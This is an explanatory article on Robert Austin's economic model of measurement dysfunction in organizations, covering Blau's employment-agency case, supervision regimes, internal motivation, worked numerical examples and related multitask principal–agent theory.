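# Robert Austin's model of measurement dysfunction: no, partial and full supervision

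## The problem Austin set out to explain

Robert Austin's model of measurement dysfunction, published in 1996, is a theory of why performance measures sometimes make an organization's work worse. In the model, a boss pays an employee to do a job with several parts and may measure none, some or all of them. Throughout his argument, Austin uses the example of a government employment agency that the sociologist Peter Blau had studied in the field decades earlier.

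Staff at an employment agency interviewed people who wanted work, looked for employers with vacancies, and referred applicants to them. Management judged the staff by how many interviews they held. Austin and Pat Larkey of Carnegie Mellon University report in a chapter of Neely's *Business performance measurement* (2002) that staff then moved most of their effort from finding vacancies to interviewing. The office placed fewer people in jobs because interviewers had fewer employers to refer them to.

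The managers noticed and went from one measure to eight. Some of the new ones were ratios, such as the share of interviews that led to a referral, which look harder to cheat because extra interviews alone no longer help. The new system seemed to work for a while. Then a repeat of Blau's study found that staff were destroying the slips for interviews that had produced no referral at the end of the day. Someone who holds ten interviews and makes four referrals scores 40 percent, but if he tears up five of the six slips without referrals, he scores 80 percent without referring anyone else. Managers later added many more measures, and staff adapted to those too.

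Some retellings are starker. Eric Nehrlich writes in his 2007 review, *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations, by Robert D. Austin*, that the staff spent all their time on interviews and none on calling companies, so the agency failed completely. Austin and Larkey write "most" and "fewer", and give no figure for the fall in placements. Their milder version is more reliable and is enough to support the argument.

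Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister, two writers on software management, define the problem in their foreword to Austin's *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (1996). An organization has a goal that it cannot measure in full, so it measures a parameter that seems to stand for the goal. For example, it might want long-term profitability and track productivity. They call it dysfunction when the parameter goes up but the organization moves further from its goal. At Blau's agency, the parameter was the number of interviews and the goal was to find jobs for applicants.

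In his second chapter, *A Closer Look at Measurement Dysfunction*, Austin defines dysfunction more broadly, as any consequence of an organization's actions that interferes with the spirit of its stated intentions. He insists on the spirit rather than the letter because an organization can get what it literally asked for, as the agency did with interviews, and still not get what it intended.

DeMarco and Lister think almost anything a manager measures will show some dysfunction. Austin is more careful in his preface, where he wants to find out which features of an organization let measurement succeed and which make it fail. His approach is more useful, because a warning that all measurement is dangerous doesn't help a manager decide when to measure.

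Blau's own conclusions were rather pessimistic. As Austin and Larkey report his view in Neely, the problem seemed to arise with any attempt to measure the organization's activity, it persisted despite every fix, and it stayed hidden from the people running the system, often until something failed badly. Optimistic reports and convenient omissions could hide it, as could outright deception.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

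Economists already had terms for part of this problem. The *principal* assigns the work and pays for it, and the *agent* does it. In the standard model, which Stephen Ross introduced in 1973 and Bengt Holmström refined in 1979, the principal wants as much valuable output as possible for as little pay as possible. The agent wants income and dislikes both effort and risk.

The problem arises because the principal cannot see how hard the agent works. Austin and Larkey, in Neely, give two reasons for this assumption. Watching the agent constantly would use up the time the principal hoped to save by hiring him. Principals also often lack the skills they hire people for, so they would not understand what they were watching.

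The principal does see a signal, a result that depends partly on effort and partly on luck. A salesperson's weekly figures are one example, since a week of rainstorms can lower them through no fault of his own. Because harder work makes a bad signal less likely, the principal can tie pay to the signal. But luck also affects the signal, so the agent now bears a risk he dislikes and wants extra pay for bearing it. Measurement therefore costs the principal more than observing effort directly would, and it leaves the two of them worse off in total. Even so, the best available contract includes pay that rises with the signal. Economists have used this result both to explain sales commissions and to recommend them.

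Blau's agency looks like a counterexample to that recommendation. Austin and Larkey trace the conflict to the standard model's assumption that there is only one kind of effort, so more of it is always better. The employment staff may have worked very hard, but they worked on the wrong tasks.

A *dimension of effort* is one part of a job to which the agent can give time and care, such as interviewing or searching for vacancies. A dimension is *critical* if the work has no value unless some effort goes into it. Searching for vacancies was critical at the agency, and the first system left it out. The *customer* is the third party in Austin's version of the model and decides what the work is worth. In Blau's case, the managers are the principal, the interviewers are the agents, and the job seekers fit most naturally as customers. A principal who looks only at the interview count can believe things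 are going well while the customers are getting less.

Austin explains that the principal cannot just write the right division of effort into an employment contract, because neither side knows in advance what the work will require. Drawing on Chester Barnard, James March and Herbert Simon, who wrote about organizations from the 1930s to the 1950s, he treats a job as a loose kind of exchange. The employee agrees to act on the employer's behalf, within limits that he finds acceptable, rather than to provide a specified service. He then learns things about the job that the employer does not know, so the employer has to leave much to the employee's discretion and cannot easily check how he has used it. Measurement with rewards attached is an attempt to regain some control.

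### Measuring to motivate and measuring to inform

Austin distinguishes two kinds of measurement by purpose. Managers use *motivational* measurement to change what people do, through bonuses, merit pay, promotion or the threat of dismissal. They use *informational* measurement to learn something, and they don't want it to change behavior, because the numbers reflect ordinary work best when people act as if nobody were measuring them.

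Motivational measurement was spreading when Austin wrote. He cites the consulting firm Hewitt Associates, which reported that the share of American companies offering variable pay to all salaried employees rose from 47 percent in 1988 to 68 percent in 1993. Bonuses and other incentive payments averaged 5.9 percent of base salary in 1993, more than the average raise of 4.3 percent.

Informational measurement comes in two forms. One serves to improve a process. Frederick Taylor, the engineer who pioneered this use, found that men loading coal and iron ore moved more weight in a day if they did not lift their maximum each time. The other form serves coordination: a print shop counts its paper so as not to run out, and a light on a car's dashboard warns of low oil. (Taylor's finding did not stay mere information for long. Afterwards the loaders had strict orders on how much to lift.)

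Austin's central point is that whether a measurement is motivational or informational depends on how it is used. Suppose a firm records how far a software project has fallen behind its plan. The measurement is motivational if the firm uses it to decide which project manager gets the biggest raise, and informational if the firm uses it to improve how it develops software or to decide when to put more people on the project. The people who design a measurement system can rarely guarantee how others will use it later.

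Austin argues that a promise never to use the numbers against anyone is not believable unless trust between workers and managers is higher than usual. It is safer for employees to assume the numbers will be used against them and to start looking good on them now. In another chapter of Neely, Austin and Jody Hoffer Gittell add that measures often become linked to rewards whatever the designers intended, and that fear of reprisal can have the same effect as a penalty even where no formal reward exists.

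The evaluation need not come from a boss. In a hypothetical case from Austin's book, a regulator grades fruit and vegetables to give buyers and sellers a common language, so that they can deal by telephone without travelling to inspect the goods. But farmers respond to the higher prices that some grades fetch.

The story that opens his first chapter, *An Introduction to Measurement Issues*, can be read the same way. Charles Schwab, the first president of Bethlehem Steel, toured his plant, counted the ingots a crew had just poured, and chalked "78" on the hearth without a word. The next day the crew had crossed it out and written "80", and the day after that "85". Managers tell this as a success for measurement, and perhaps it was one. It also shows how easily a count can become a target, since Schwab offered no bonus and gave no order. The chalk recorded only the number of ingots, so it would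 have shown the same 85 if the crew had poured them less carefully to get there.

Austin objects to a comparison popular among advocates of measurement. Robert Kaplan and David Norton, who proposed the "balanced scorecard" of financial and non-financial measures in 1992, likened a manager to a pilot who needs readings such as fuel, air speed and altitude. Austin replies that the parts of an airplane don't know they are being measured and have no goals of their own, whereas the parts of an organization are people, most of whom want to look good to whoever hands out the rewards. To make the comparison accurate, he fills the plane with gremlins who work the wing flaps and the fuel flow. They also control what reaches the cockpit instruments, because they are afraid the pilot might replace them. The plane could then fly into a mountain while all its instruments showed smooth progress.

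Austin calls purely informational measurement of people nearly impossible outside theory. He allows two exceptions, though neither sounds common. The measures could be so good that nobody has room to subvert them, or the culture could make using measurement to judge people unthinkable. *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (2018) goes a little further than Austin does, taking him to mean that purely informational measures of people do not exist.

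### Ridgway, Campbell and the thesis

Others had noticed these problems before Austin, and he starts from two older findings. In a 1956 article on the dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements, V. F. Ridgway observed that people probably read even a purely informational measure as a definition of what matters in their job. That explains how a measure can redirect effort even when no reward is attached to it. Austin and Larkey, in Neely, also report Ridgway's sweeping conclusion that quantitative measures harm overall performance whether an organization uses one, several, or a composite.

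The other source is Donald Campbell, who had proposed running government social programs as quasi-experiments with measurement built in. His 1979 law holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. These are separate kinds of damage, and Blau's agency had both. The destroyed slips corrupted the indicator, while the neglected search for vacancies distorted the work itself without anyone falsifying a record.

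These authors lacked a mechanism to explain when the damage occurs. Austin looked for one in his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon, which won an award, according to his publisher, Dorset House. DeMarco and Lister received the thesis without asking for it. Austin had interviewed DeMarco for it a year earlier, but DeMarco had forgotten. They read it, sent copies to colleagues, and pressed Austin to turn it into a book. By the time of Neely's volume, Austin was at Harvard Business School.

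Austin organizes the book around three questions: how organizations should use measurement to become more efficient and effective, why real ones so often use it in ways that fail or do harm, and what follows in practice. He read across economics, management, statistics and theater, and he interviewed eight experts on software measurement, but he derives his answers mainly from a model like those economists use. He concedes in his fourth chapter, *How Economists Approach the Measurement Problem*, that many economic models simplify so drastically that it is hard to take them seriously as descriptions of real organizations, but he still borrows ideas from them. Nehrlich thinks the modeling is the weakest part of the book, because Austin offers very little data to justify his assumptions. The objection is fair, so support for the theory has to come largely from elsewhere.

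The claim itself is easy to state. Whether measurement backfires depends on whether it covers the critical dimensions of the work. If the principal measures and rewards some of them and leaves out others, effort drains away from those left out, and the customer can end up worse off than if the principal had measured nothing and relied on the agent's own wish to do the job well. If the measures cover every critical dimension, the harm does not arise. (Austin's names for the three arrangements are partial, no and full supervision.)

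The second half of that claim contradicts Ridgway, for whom several measures were no safer than one. It also has to account for the agency, where eight measures did not stop the staff after the managers' first repair, and neither did the many that came later. Austin can answer that a longer list may still leave out something critical. The torn-up slips are harder to explain that way, because staff were falsifying a ratio the managers already measured. So covering every critical dimension is not enough by itself, and the agent must also be unable to fake the measures.

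## How the model works

Austin builds his model in the fifth and sixth chapters of the book. He begins the fifth, *Constructing a Model of Measurement and Dysfunction*, by explaining what he thinks a model is for. A real workplace is often too complex to reason about with confidence, so he turns a few of its details into simple assumptions and works out what follows. The conclusions can only be as good as the assumptions, but anyone who dislikes them has to find the assumption or step that is wrong, which is an advantage over a collection of stories about bad measures.

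Austin also keeps the agent's job as simple as he can, with only two tasks. In Blau's employment agency, these are interviewing applicants and referring them to employers. Austin concedes in *A Summary of the Model* that most jobs have more tasks, but he uses two to make the explanations easier and says the arguments extend to more. The model needs at least two because an agent with only one task could not put his effort into the wrong one.

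### A map of the job

A chart can show how the agent divides a week's work, with effort on interviews along the bottom and effort on referrals up the side. The point (5, 3) stands for five units of effort on interviews and three on referrals. It lies on the diagonal line from (8, 0) to (0, 8), which contains every way of spending eight units in total. Diagonals farther from the bottom-left corner stand for more total effort. The last one marks the agent's capacity, the most effort he can give, whatever anyone pays him.

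A second set of lines shows the customer's preferences. Some divisions of effort are worth the same to the customer, because a little more of one activity can make up for a little less of the other. Austin calls a line through such points a *same-value line*. An agent who moves along one of these lines leaves the customer equally well off, and an agent who moves to a higher-value line makes the customer better off.

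The shape of the lines near the edges of the chart depends on which dimensions are critical. A dimension is critical if the work is worth nothing without it. A pleasant manner may make an interview more useful, but it isn't critical, because an applicant can still get a job after a brusque interview. Referring applicants is critical, since nobody gets a job through an agency that never refers anyone. If interviewing and referring are both critical, every point on the two edges of the chart is worth zero, however far out it lies.

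The point that the customer values most on the diagonal for eight units is the best mix for that amount of effort. If that point is (5, 3), an agent who chooses (8, 0) works just as hard but produces nothing. Each diagonal has its own best mix, and Austin's *best-mix path* is the line that runs from the corner of the chart through all of them. An ideal agent would move out along this path as he worked harder.

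In the simplest case, the customer always wants effort split in the same proportions, so the path is straight. *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* gives the example of a customer who wants 40 percent of the effort to go into cooking and 60 percent into cleaning. The path would bend if, for example, an employment office needed to spend a growing share of its time looking for employers as it got busier.

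### What the three parties know and want

Making the customer the only judge of the work gives Austin a standard that doesn't depend on the measures or on the principal's opinion. Without it, a boss who rewarded interviews and got interviews would have no grounds for complaint. The principal cares about the customer because of money. As Austin explains in *Designing Incentive Systems*, she wants the largest possible difference between the revenue from the agent's effort and his pay, and she raises revenue by giving the customer more value. (A public employment office sells nothing, so there one has to think of whatever its managers gain when people find work.)

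The principal also knows what the customer wants, including the shape of the same-value lines. This assumption makes Austin's conclusion harder to dismiss, though it may seem odd after his third chapter, where he stresses how much an employee learns about a job that the employer doesn't know. If the principal misunderstood the customer, she would obviously reward the wrong things. But measurement can still go wrong when she knows what the customer wants and wants to act on it, because she cannot see how the agent divides his effort unless she measures it.

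The principal also cannot wait for the results and pay the agent for them. In *Three Ways of Supervising the Agent*, Austin says that a principal who measures nothing cannot tie pay to performance, because she does not observe it. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) more explicitly allows that the principal may never observe her own returns from the work. If she could see the value each agent gave the customer, she could pay him for exactly that, and he would have no reason to neglect anything the customer cared about.

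The agent must also know the best mix, or he could not choose it when left to himself. *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* identifies this as the critical assumption, because most organizations try to keep customer knowledge within product management. Nehrlich makes a similar objection in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations, by Robert D. Austin*. He takes Austin to assume that employees know better than their managers how to divide their effort, and points out that this would not be true of a recent graduate whose manager has twenty years' experience.

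In the model, the agent doesn't need to know the customer better than the principal does, since both know the customer equally well. But he does need to know the customer well enough, and the graduate may not. The graduate would then divide his effort in the wrong proportions out of ignorance, even if he had no incentive to neglect anything.

Asking customers may not reveal all the critical dimensions. In a passage that the same review quotes, Austin observes that customers mention only one of three kinds of wish. They name the things they want and don't expect to get automatically. They leave out whatever they assume every product of the type will have, and they cannot name qualities they would like but have never thought of. The first omission is a particular problem for a manager who bases her measures on customers' answers, because she could miss something without which the work is worthless.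 A job seeker, for example, might ask for a short commute but would hardly think to ask for a vacancy that really exists.

Austin gives the agent three motives in *Bringing Internal Motivation into the Model*. Two of them, wanting money and disliking work, come from the older models. The agent dislikes effort on both tasks equally, so (5, 3) and (8, 0) are equally unpleasant to him, and the principal has to pay him more as his total effort rises. Free time is also worth more to someone who has little of it left, so each further unit of effort is likely to cost the principal more than the one before.

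The third motive is internal motivation. Austin and Larkey, in Neely, distinguish it from external motivation, which depends on outcomes that anyone can check. An internally motivated person judges his own work. In the model, the agent gets enough satisfaction from work the customer values that he will do some of it without extra pay, until his dislike of effort outweighs the satisfaction.

Nehrlich also doubts this assumption, because in his experience not every employee wants to do the right thing for the company or the customer. Austin and Larkey, in Neely, describe a different weakness in it. The head of a software start-up told them about one of her most talented developers, who cared about the company's success but was ideologically opposed to software patents. While the company was struggling to survive and working to a client's deadline, he was writing a program to generate random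 patent applications, apparently to frustrate the patent authorities. He still finished the client's work on time. He had plenty of internal motivation, but some of it had nothing to do with the customer, and Austin's argument depends on the agent's own idea of good work being close to the customer's.

All of these assumptions about the agent fit into one line. Write *x* for effort on interviews and *y* for effort on referrals. *V*(*x*, *y*) is the value to the customer, *C*(*x* + *y*) is how much the agent minds the total effort, and *m* is the strength of his internal motivation. He then chooses *x* and *y* to make

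pay + *m* · *V*(*x*, *y*) − *C*(*x* + *y*)

as large as possible. The principal can change his choice by changing how his pay depends on *x* and *y*, and Austin considers three ways of doing this.

### No supervision

If the principal leaves the agent alone, she measures nothing and pays him a flat rate, so his pay is the same whatever he does. For any given total effort, his dislike of it is also the same however he divides it. Only *m* · *V* depends on the division, so he chooses the best mix, which maximizes it.

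Even a slight wish to help the customer is enough to make the agent divide his effort in the best mix, because he doesn't mind which task it goes to. The strength of that wish determines how far along the best-mix path he goes. So the customer gets work in the right proportions, but usually less of it than the principal would be willing to pay for.

The principal can try to increase the agent's effort without measuring anything. In *Comparing Delegatory and Measurement-Based Management*, Austin treats the money she invests in delegation as a way to decide how far along the best-mix path the unsupervised agent ends up. In the formula, she is paying for a higher *m*, which moves him outward along the path.

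If *m* is zero, however, an agent on flat pay does nothing, and the customer gets nothing. No system of measurement could leave the customer with less. Austin's claim that measuring some of the work can be worse than measuring none therefore applies only to agents who would do something useful without being measured.

### Full supervision

Under full supervision, the principal measures both critical dimensions and ties pay to them. Paying the same bonus for a unit of effort on either task would make the agent work harder. But if he has no internal motivation, he will be indifferent between (5, 3) and (8, 0), since both earn the same bonus for the same effort. The principal therefore cannot count on getting (5, 3), the only one of the two that is worth anything to her.

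She has to specify the mix to be sure of it, so Austin lets her set a particular division, such as (5, 3), as the target. The older model had only a total, such as eight units. She can then use a *forcing contract*, which pays the agent an agreed amount if he meets the target and much less if he falls short. He accepts as long as the pay makes up for the effort.

The agent's effort then falls on the best-mix path, farther out than it would under flat pay. The principal decides how far out by comparing the revenue from each possible target with what she must pay the agent to reach it. The customer gets more value than an unsupervised agent with the same internal motivation would provide, and the agent neglects nothing critical.

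The principal no longer has to trust the agent, because the contract would get (5, 3) even from someone who cared nothing for the customer. But she has to be right about the best mix herself. If she wrongly thinks the customer wants (6, 2), the customer will get (6, 2).

Austin makes two simplifications here. His basic model assumes that the principal sees the effort on any dimension she has measured, and he puts off measures that are right only with some probability until the extensions in his eighteenth chapter. Full supervision also covers only the critical dimensions. In a job with more than two parts, there may be some that improve the work without being critical, such as the pleasant manner at interviews. If they go unmeasured, they will lose effort to the measured ones as well. The customer loses less that way than from the neglect of something critical, but the mix is no longer quite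 the best one. (Measurement costs money too, which is often the principal's main reason for not measuring everything.)

### Partial supervision and the choice path

Now suppose the principal measures interviews but not referrals, and pays a bonus *b* for each unit of effort on interviews. The agent's next unit of effort earns him the bonus and the satisfaction of helping the customer if he spends it on interviews, but only the satisfaction if he spends it on referrals. So he moves effort from referrals to interviews until the two are equally attractive again.

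By then the customer would value another unit of effort on referrals more than another unit on interviews, by exactly *b* / *m* as long as the agent still does some of both. A larger bonus widens this difference, and stronger internal motivation narrows it. An agent with no internal motivation has no preference between the tasks. This makes him easy to rely on under flat pay, but it also means that even a tiny bonus will move all his effort into interviews.

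Austin separates two effects of such an incentive. The bonus makes work more rewarding, so the agent does more of it. This *extra effort* is the reason for having incentives. The bonus also changes how the agent divides his effort, which is *distortion*.

The map shows how much the customer gains from extra effort and loses from distortion. The gain is the rise in value along the best-mix path from the point the agent would choose on flat pay to the diagonal for his new total effort. This is what the customer would have gained if the agent had kept to the best mix. The loss is the fall in value along that diagonal from the best-mix path to the point the agent actually chose. The customer comes out ahead if the gain is larger than the loss.

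As the principal gradually raises the bonus, the agent's successive choices form a line that Austin calls the *choice path*. It starts on the best-mix path, at the point the agent would have chosen on flat pay, and then bends away toward the axis for interviews.

The first stretch of the choice path can benefit the customer. At the best mix, one more unit of effort is worth the same to the customer on either task, so moving a small amount from referrals to interviews does almost no harm, while any increase in total effort helps. While the agent still has spare time, he may do the extra interviews mostly by giving up leisure, leaving referrals nearly unchanged.

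As the bonus grows, the interview count keeps rising, but each unit of effort that the agent moves away from referrals reduces the value to the customer by more than the last. The agent also gets closer to his capacity, where any further effort on interviews has to come out of referrals. With a large enough bonus, he puts nearly all of his limited effort into interviews, and because referrals are critical, the value of his work approaches zero. Before that, the choice path crosses back over the same-value line on which it began, and from there on the customer would have been better off if the principal had measured nothing.

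The bonus's effect depends heavily on the agent's spare capacity. If he was already working as hard as he could on flat pay, the bonus cannot produce extra effort. It can only distort how he divides his effort, so the customer loses from the first step, though only slightly initially.

A rise followed by a fall would fit what happened at Blau's agency, where the system of eight measures seemed to work for a while. But the case isn't strong evidence for this part of the model, because the staff may have needed time to find out that they could improve their ratios by destroying slips.

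The choice path also shows that partial supervision is not always a mistake. *Comparing Delegatory and Measurement-Based Management* lists no, partial and full supervision as possible results of the optimal investment in measurement. A principal who keeps the bonus small may stay on the part of the path where extra effort outweighs distortion. Austin's warning applies to rewards that are strong relative to the agent's internal motivation and spare capacity.

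### What Austin added to earlier models

Holmstrom's Nobel lecture (2018) groups the early literature, including Ross's 1973 paper, under the heading of the one-dimensional "effort" model. On Austin's chart, such a model would have a single axis, so distortion would not arise.

Holmstrom and Milgrom had already modeled an agent with several tasks, and Austin says he wants to go beyond their model. He keeps one important assumption from most of their analysis, that the agent's cost depends only on his total effort or attention. As they point out, this guarantees that higher pay for one task draws some attention away from the others.

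One of Austin's additions is the customer. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the benefits of the work go directly to the principal, whereas Austin's principal earns only by satisfying the customer. This changes the mathematics less than one might expect, because she knows what the customer wants and profits from providing it, so her revenue could almost replace the customer's value in the model. Adding the customer makes dysfunction easier to recognize, because the customer can get less while the principal's figures improve.

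Internal motivation is the more important addition, although it was not entirely new to economists. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that if the agent's private cost is the exact opposite of the principal's benefit, the two want the same thing, and flat pay gives the best possible result. Their model also allows an agent to do some valuable work for a fixed fee. Austin and Larkey remark in Neely that internal motivation would surprise nobody who studies behavior in organizations but is unusual in economic theory, which mostly treats the wishes of principal and agent as opposed and as given from outside.

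According to Austin and Larkey, Holmström and Milgrom did not ask how a principal could get more value out of internal motivation, or when she could rely on it to control the work. Austin's model can address both questions. His agent shares the customer's interest to some degree, and the principal can compare the cost of strengthening that interest with the cost of measuring the agent.

### The argument in numbered steps

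The first seven statements are the premises of the argument, and the other four follow from them.

1. The customer alone decides what the work is worth, and for any given amount of effort there is a best mix.
2. Each dimension under discussion is critical, so the work is worth nothing unless some effort goes into it.
3. The principal and the agent both know the best mix.
4. The agent has a limited capacity for effort. He dislikes effort, and he dislikes it equally on every dimension.
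5. The agent has some internal motivation, and it favors the same work that the customer values.
6. The principal cannot pay the agent according to the value that the customer receives. She can reward effort only on the dimensions that she measures.
7. The measures are accurate, and the agent cannot fake them.
8. From 3, 4 and 5: on flat pay, the agent does some work and divides it in the best mix.
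9. From 4, 6 and 8: if the principal rewards some critical dimensions and not others, the agent's effort shifts toward the rewarded ones and away from the best mix, even if he works harder in total.
10. From 2, 4, 8 and 9: if those rewards are strong enough, distortion outweighs any extra effort, and the customer is worse off than under no supervision.
11. From 3, 4, 6 and 7: if the principal measures every critical dimension and pays for the best mix, she can get more effort than she would for flat pay, without distortion.

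## When measuring some tasks is worse than measuring none

Readers of Austin's book have drawn nearly opposite lessons about partial supervision. *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* concludes that incentives are bound to be dysfunctional if any important dimension goes unmeasured. Günther and Grüning (2002), in *On the Selection of Measures to Quantify Organisational Performance*, take Austin to recommend measuring and rewarding performance even when the principal cannot observe one of the dimensions. On their reading, his model supports tools such as the balanced scorecard. A numerical example shows how the model can lead to both views.

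### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from Austin. As before, *x* is the agent's effort on interviews and *y* is his effort on referrals. Suppose the value to the customer is

*V* = 2√(*xy*).

Both tasks are critical, because *V* is zero if either *x* or *y* is zero. For a given total effort, *V* is highest when the agent splits his effort equally between the tasks, and it then equals the total. Two units of effort split this way are worth 2 to the customer, and three units are worth 3.

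The agent chooses *x* and *y* to make

pay + 4*V* − (*x* + *y*)³/3

as large as possible. The 4 is his internal motivation, *m*. The last term is his dislike of effort, which grows quickly: if he doubles his total effort, the next unit becomes four times as unpleasant.

Now let the principal pay a bonus *b* for each unit of effort on interviews and nothing for referrals. The agent adds effort to each task until a little more of it would bring him exactly as much as it costs him:

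- for interviews, *b* + 4√(*y*/*x*) = (*x* + *y*)²
- for referrals, 4√(*x*/*y*) = (*x* + *y*)²

Without a bonus, both conditions can hold only if *x* and *y* are equal, which gives *x* = *y* = 1 and *V* = 2.

With a bonus, it helps to write *r* for √(*x*/*y*). This is 1 at the best mix and grows as the agent tilts his effort toward interviews. The two conditions then give

*r* − 1/*r* = *b*/4, and *x* + *y* = 2√*r*.

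So a larger bonus increases total effort but makes its division more uneven. The value to the customer is 2(*x* + *y*)/(*r* + 1/*r*), which rises with total effort and falls as the division becomes more uneven.

If the principal instead pays the same bonus on both tasks, the agent has no reason to favor either one. He splits his effort equally, and his total effort is √(4 + *b*).

| Bonus per unit of effort | *x* | *y* | Total effort | *V*, before wages |
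|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 on interviews only | 1.84 | 0.70 | 2.54 | 2.28 |
| 20 on interviews only | 4.39 | 0.16 | 4.56 | 1.69 |
| 4 on both | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 20 on both | 2.45 | 2.45 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The bonus of 4 on interviews helps the customer even though the agent does fewer referrals than before. His extra effort, divided in the best mix, would have added about 0.54 to *V*, and distortion takes away only about 0.27. With the bonus of 20, he works more than twice as hard as he did on flat pay. The extra effort would have added about 2.56, but distortion takes away about 2.86.

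*V* is highest at a bonus of about 4.6 and falls back to 2.00 at about 12.35. Any larger bonus leaves the customer worse off than no measurement. Effort on interviews rises with the bonus throughout, from 1.00 on flat pay to 3.38 at the break-even bonus and 4.39 at a bonus of 20. In his third chapter, Austin describes this as employees putting in more effort but in the wrong way.

The table leaves out wages, which make strong partial incentives look even worse. The principal can lower the flat part of the agent's pay when she adds a bonus, so the bonus costs her only the net increase in total pay needed to leave him as well off as before. A bonus of 1 on interviews costs about 0.10 and raises *V* by 0.11. A bonus of 4 costs about 1.7 and raises *V* by 0.28. A bonus of 20 would cost about 30 and make the customer worse off. Paying 20 on both tasks would cost about 25, less than paying it on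 one, because the agent gets more satisfaction from the result.

So a partial incentive can help the customer without being worth the money to the principal. The principal recovers the cost of the bonus of 4 only if it earns more than about 6.2 for each unit of *V*.

### Changing the assumptions

These results depend on how the agent feels about effort and the customer. The next table gives *V* with one assumption changed at a time.

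| Case | No bonus | 4 on interviews | 20 on interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.00 | 2.28 | 1.69 |
| Dislike of effort is (*x* + *y*)²/2 | 4.00 | 5.79 | 7.71 |
| Total effort fixed at 2 | 2.00 | 1.79 | 0.74 |
| No internal motivation (*m* = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The bonus halves *m* | 2.00 | 1.55 | 0.88 |

In the second row, the agent's dislike of effort grows more slowly, and partial pay never does worse than no supervision. *V* keeps rising toward 8 as the bonus grows. The agent still neglects referrals, but he does so much more interviewing that the customer gains anyway. At a bonus of 20, he puts in about 20.8 units of effort, compared with 4 on flat pay.

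Few people could work five times as hard as they normally do. Austin's agent has a limited capacity. If the limit here were 10 units, *V* would start to fall once he reached it, and would drop below its flat-pay level at a bonus of about 18.3. So with a limit, partial pay eventually does harm even in this case.

An agent whose total effort is fixed cannot work harder, so any partial bonus makes the customer worse off. Such an agent may resemble a conscientious employee who already works as many hours as he can.

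If *m* is zero, the customer gets nothing with or without the bonus, but with the bonus the principal pays for useless work. A bonus of 4 would buy two units of interviewing at a cost of 8.

In the last row, the bonus itself weakens the agent's wish to help the customer. According to *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, Austin thinks external rewards usually ruin internal motivation. If a bonus of 4 cuts *m* from 4 to 2, *V* falls to 1.55, although the agent still works slightly harder than he did on flat pay. A drop in *m* of just under a quarter, to about 3.09, is enough to cancel the benefit of the bonus. The case for weak partial incentives is therefore fragile if pay weakens motivation in practice. Paying 4 on both tasks would be safer, since *V* would still be about 2.45 if *m* halved.

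### A published calculation

Günther and Grüning based their model on Austin's and on Holmstrom and Milgrom's, and added the cost of measurement and the possibility of error. Their agent has some internal motivation, and the customer's value is the product of his efforts on two tasks. The principal demands a certain amount of effort on one task and pays the agent only if he provides it, rather than paying a bonus for each unit.

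In the main example, an agent left alone puts 2.29 units of effort into each task, which gives the customer a value of 5.22. For each extra unit the principal gets him to put into the first task, he takes three quarters of a unit away from the second. Her best choice is to demand 2.67 units on the first task. He then puts 2.00 units into the second, and the value rises to 5.33. If she demands more than about 3.05 units, the customer is worse off than with no supervision. If she demands 5.33 units, the agent drops the second task and his work is worth nothing to the customer.

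This is the same rise and fall as in the example above, but the gain is much smaller. At its best, partial supervision adds about 2 percent to the customer's value. The principal earns 0.8 for each unit of value, so she gains less than 0.09. If measuring the first task cost more than that, she would do better with no supervision.

Günther and Grüning nevertheless advise organizations to measure and reward any relevant dimension they can measure reliably at reasonable cost. Their own example supports this only weakly. In it, a principal who chooses her demand carefully can gain a little, but one who asks for about a third more than the agent would have done unasked already causes harm. Günther and Grüning also concede that most of their functions are arbitrary, and that their agent sometimes works even though doing so leaves him worse off overall.

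In Günther and Grüning's example, the agent's dislike of effort also rises with the square of his effort, as in the second row of the table above, where partial pay was always better than none. The results differ because the two customers value effort differently. With *V* = 2√(*xy*), a tiny amount of effort on a neglected task is worth a great deal to the customer, so an agent who cares about the customer never drops the task completely. In their example, the first bit of effort is worth much less, and at some point the agent drops the task. Whether partial pay is safe therefore depends on what the customer loses through neglect as well as on how hard the agent can work.

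### Holmstrom and Milgrom's answer

In the older theory, which assumed one kind of effort, a principal had no reason to ignore a useful measure. Holmstrom, in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that any additional information about the agent's effort, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. In one of his examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. If the principal sees only how long it ran, he puts in half as much effort under the best contract as he would if she could watch him work. Anything else she learned about his effort would help to reduce this shortfall.

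Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an agent has several tasks, a principal may do best to ignore a perfectly accurate measure of something she wants.

In their model, the agent chooses how much effort to give each task, at a personal cost *C*, and his work brings the principal an expected benefit *B*. She doesn't see his effort directly, but for each task she can measure, she sees the effort plus a random error. The agent's pay is a fixed amount plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. The best contract maximizes the principal's benefit minus the agent's cost of effort and the cost of the risk he bears. The fixed part of his pay only determines how the two share this total.

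Holmstrom and Milgrom had shown in 1987 that paying a constant rate per unit is the best contract if the agent can keep adjusting his effort as he sees his results come in. They think the model best suits piece rates and commissions over a month to a year, though they admit to applying it more widely.

They use it to explain a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. Some opponents preferred a fixed wage to incentives based on the tests alone.

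Call basic skills task 1 and higher-order thinking task 2. Suppose the teacher does some of both without a bonus. The best rate of pay for measured basic skills is then

α₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ · *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *ρ*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)].

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what the principal gains from a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it. *C*₁₂ measures how much extra effort on one task raises the burden of adding effort to the other. *ρ* measures how much the teacher dislikes risk, and σ² measures the random error in the test scores.

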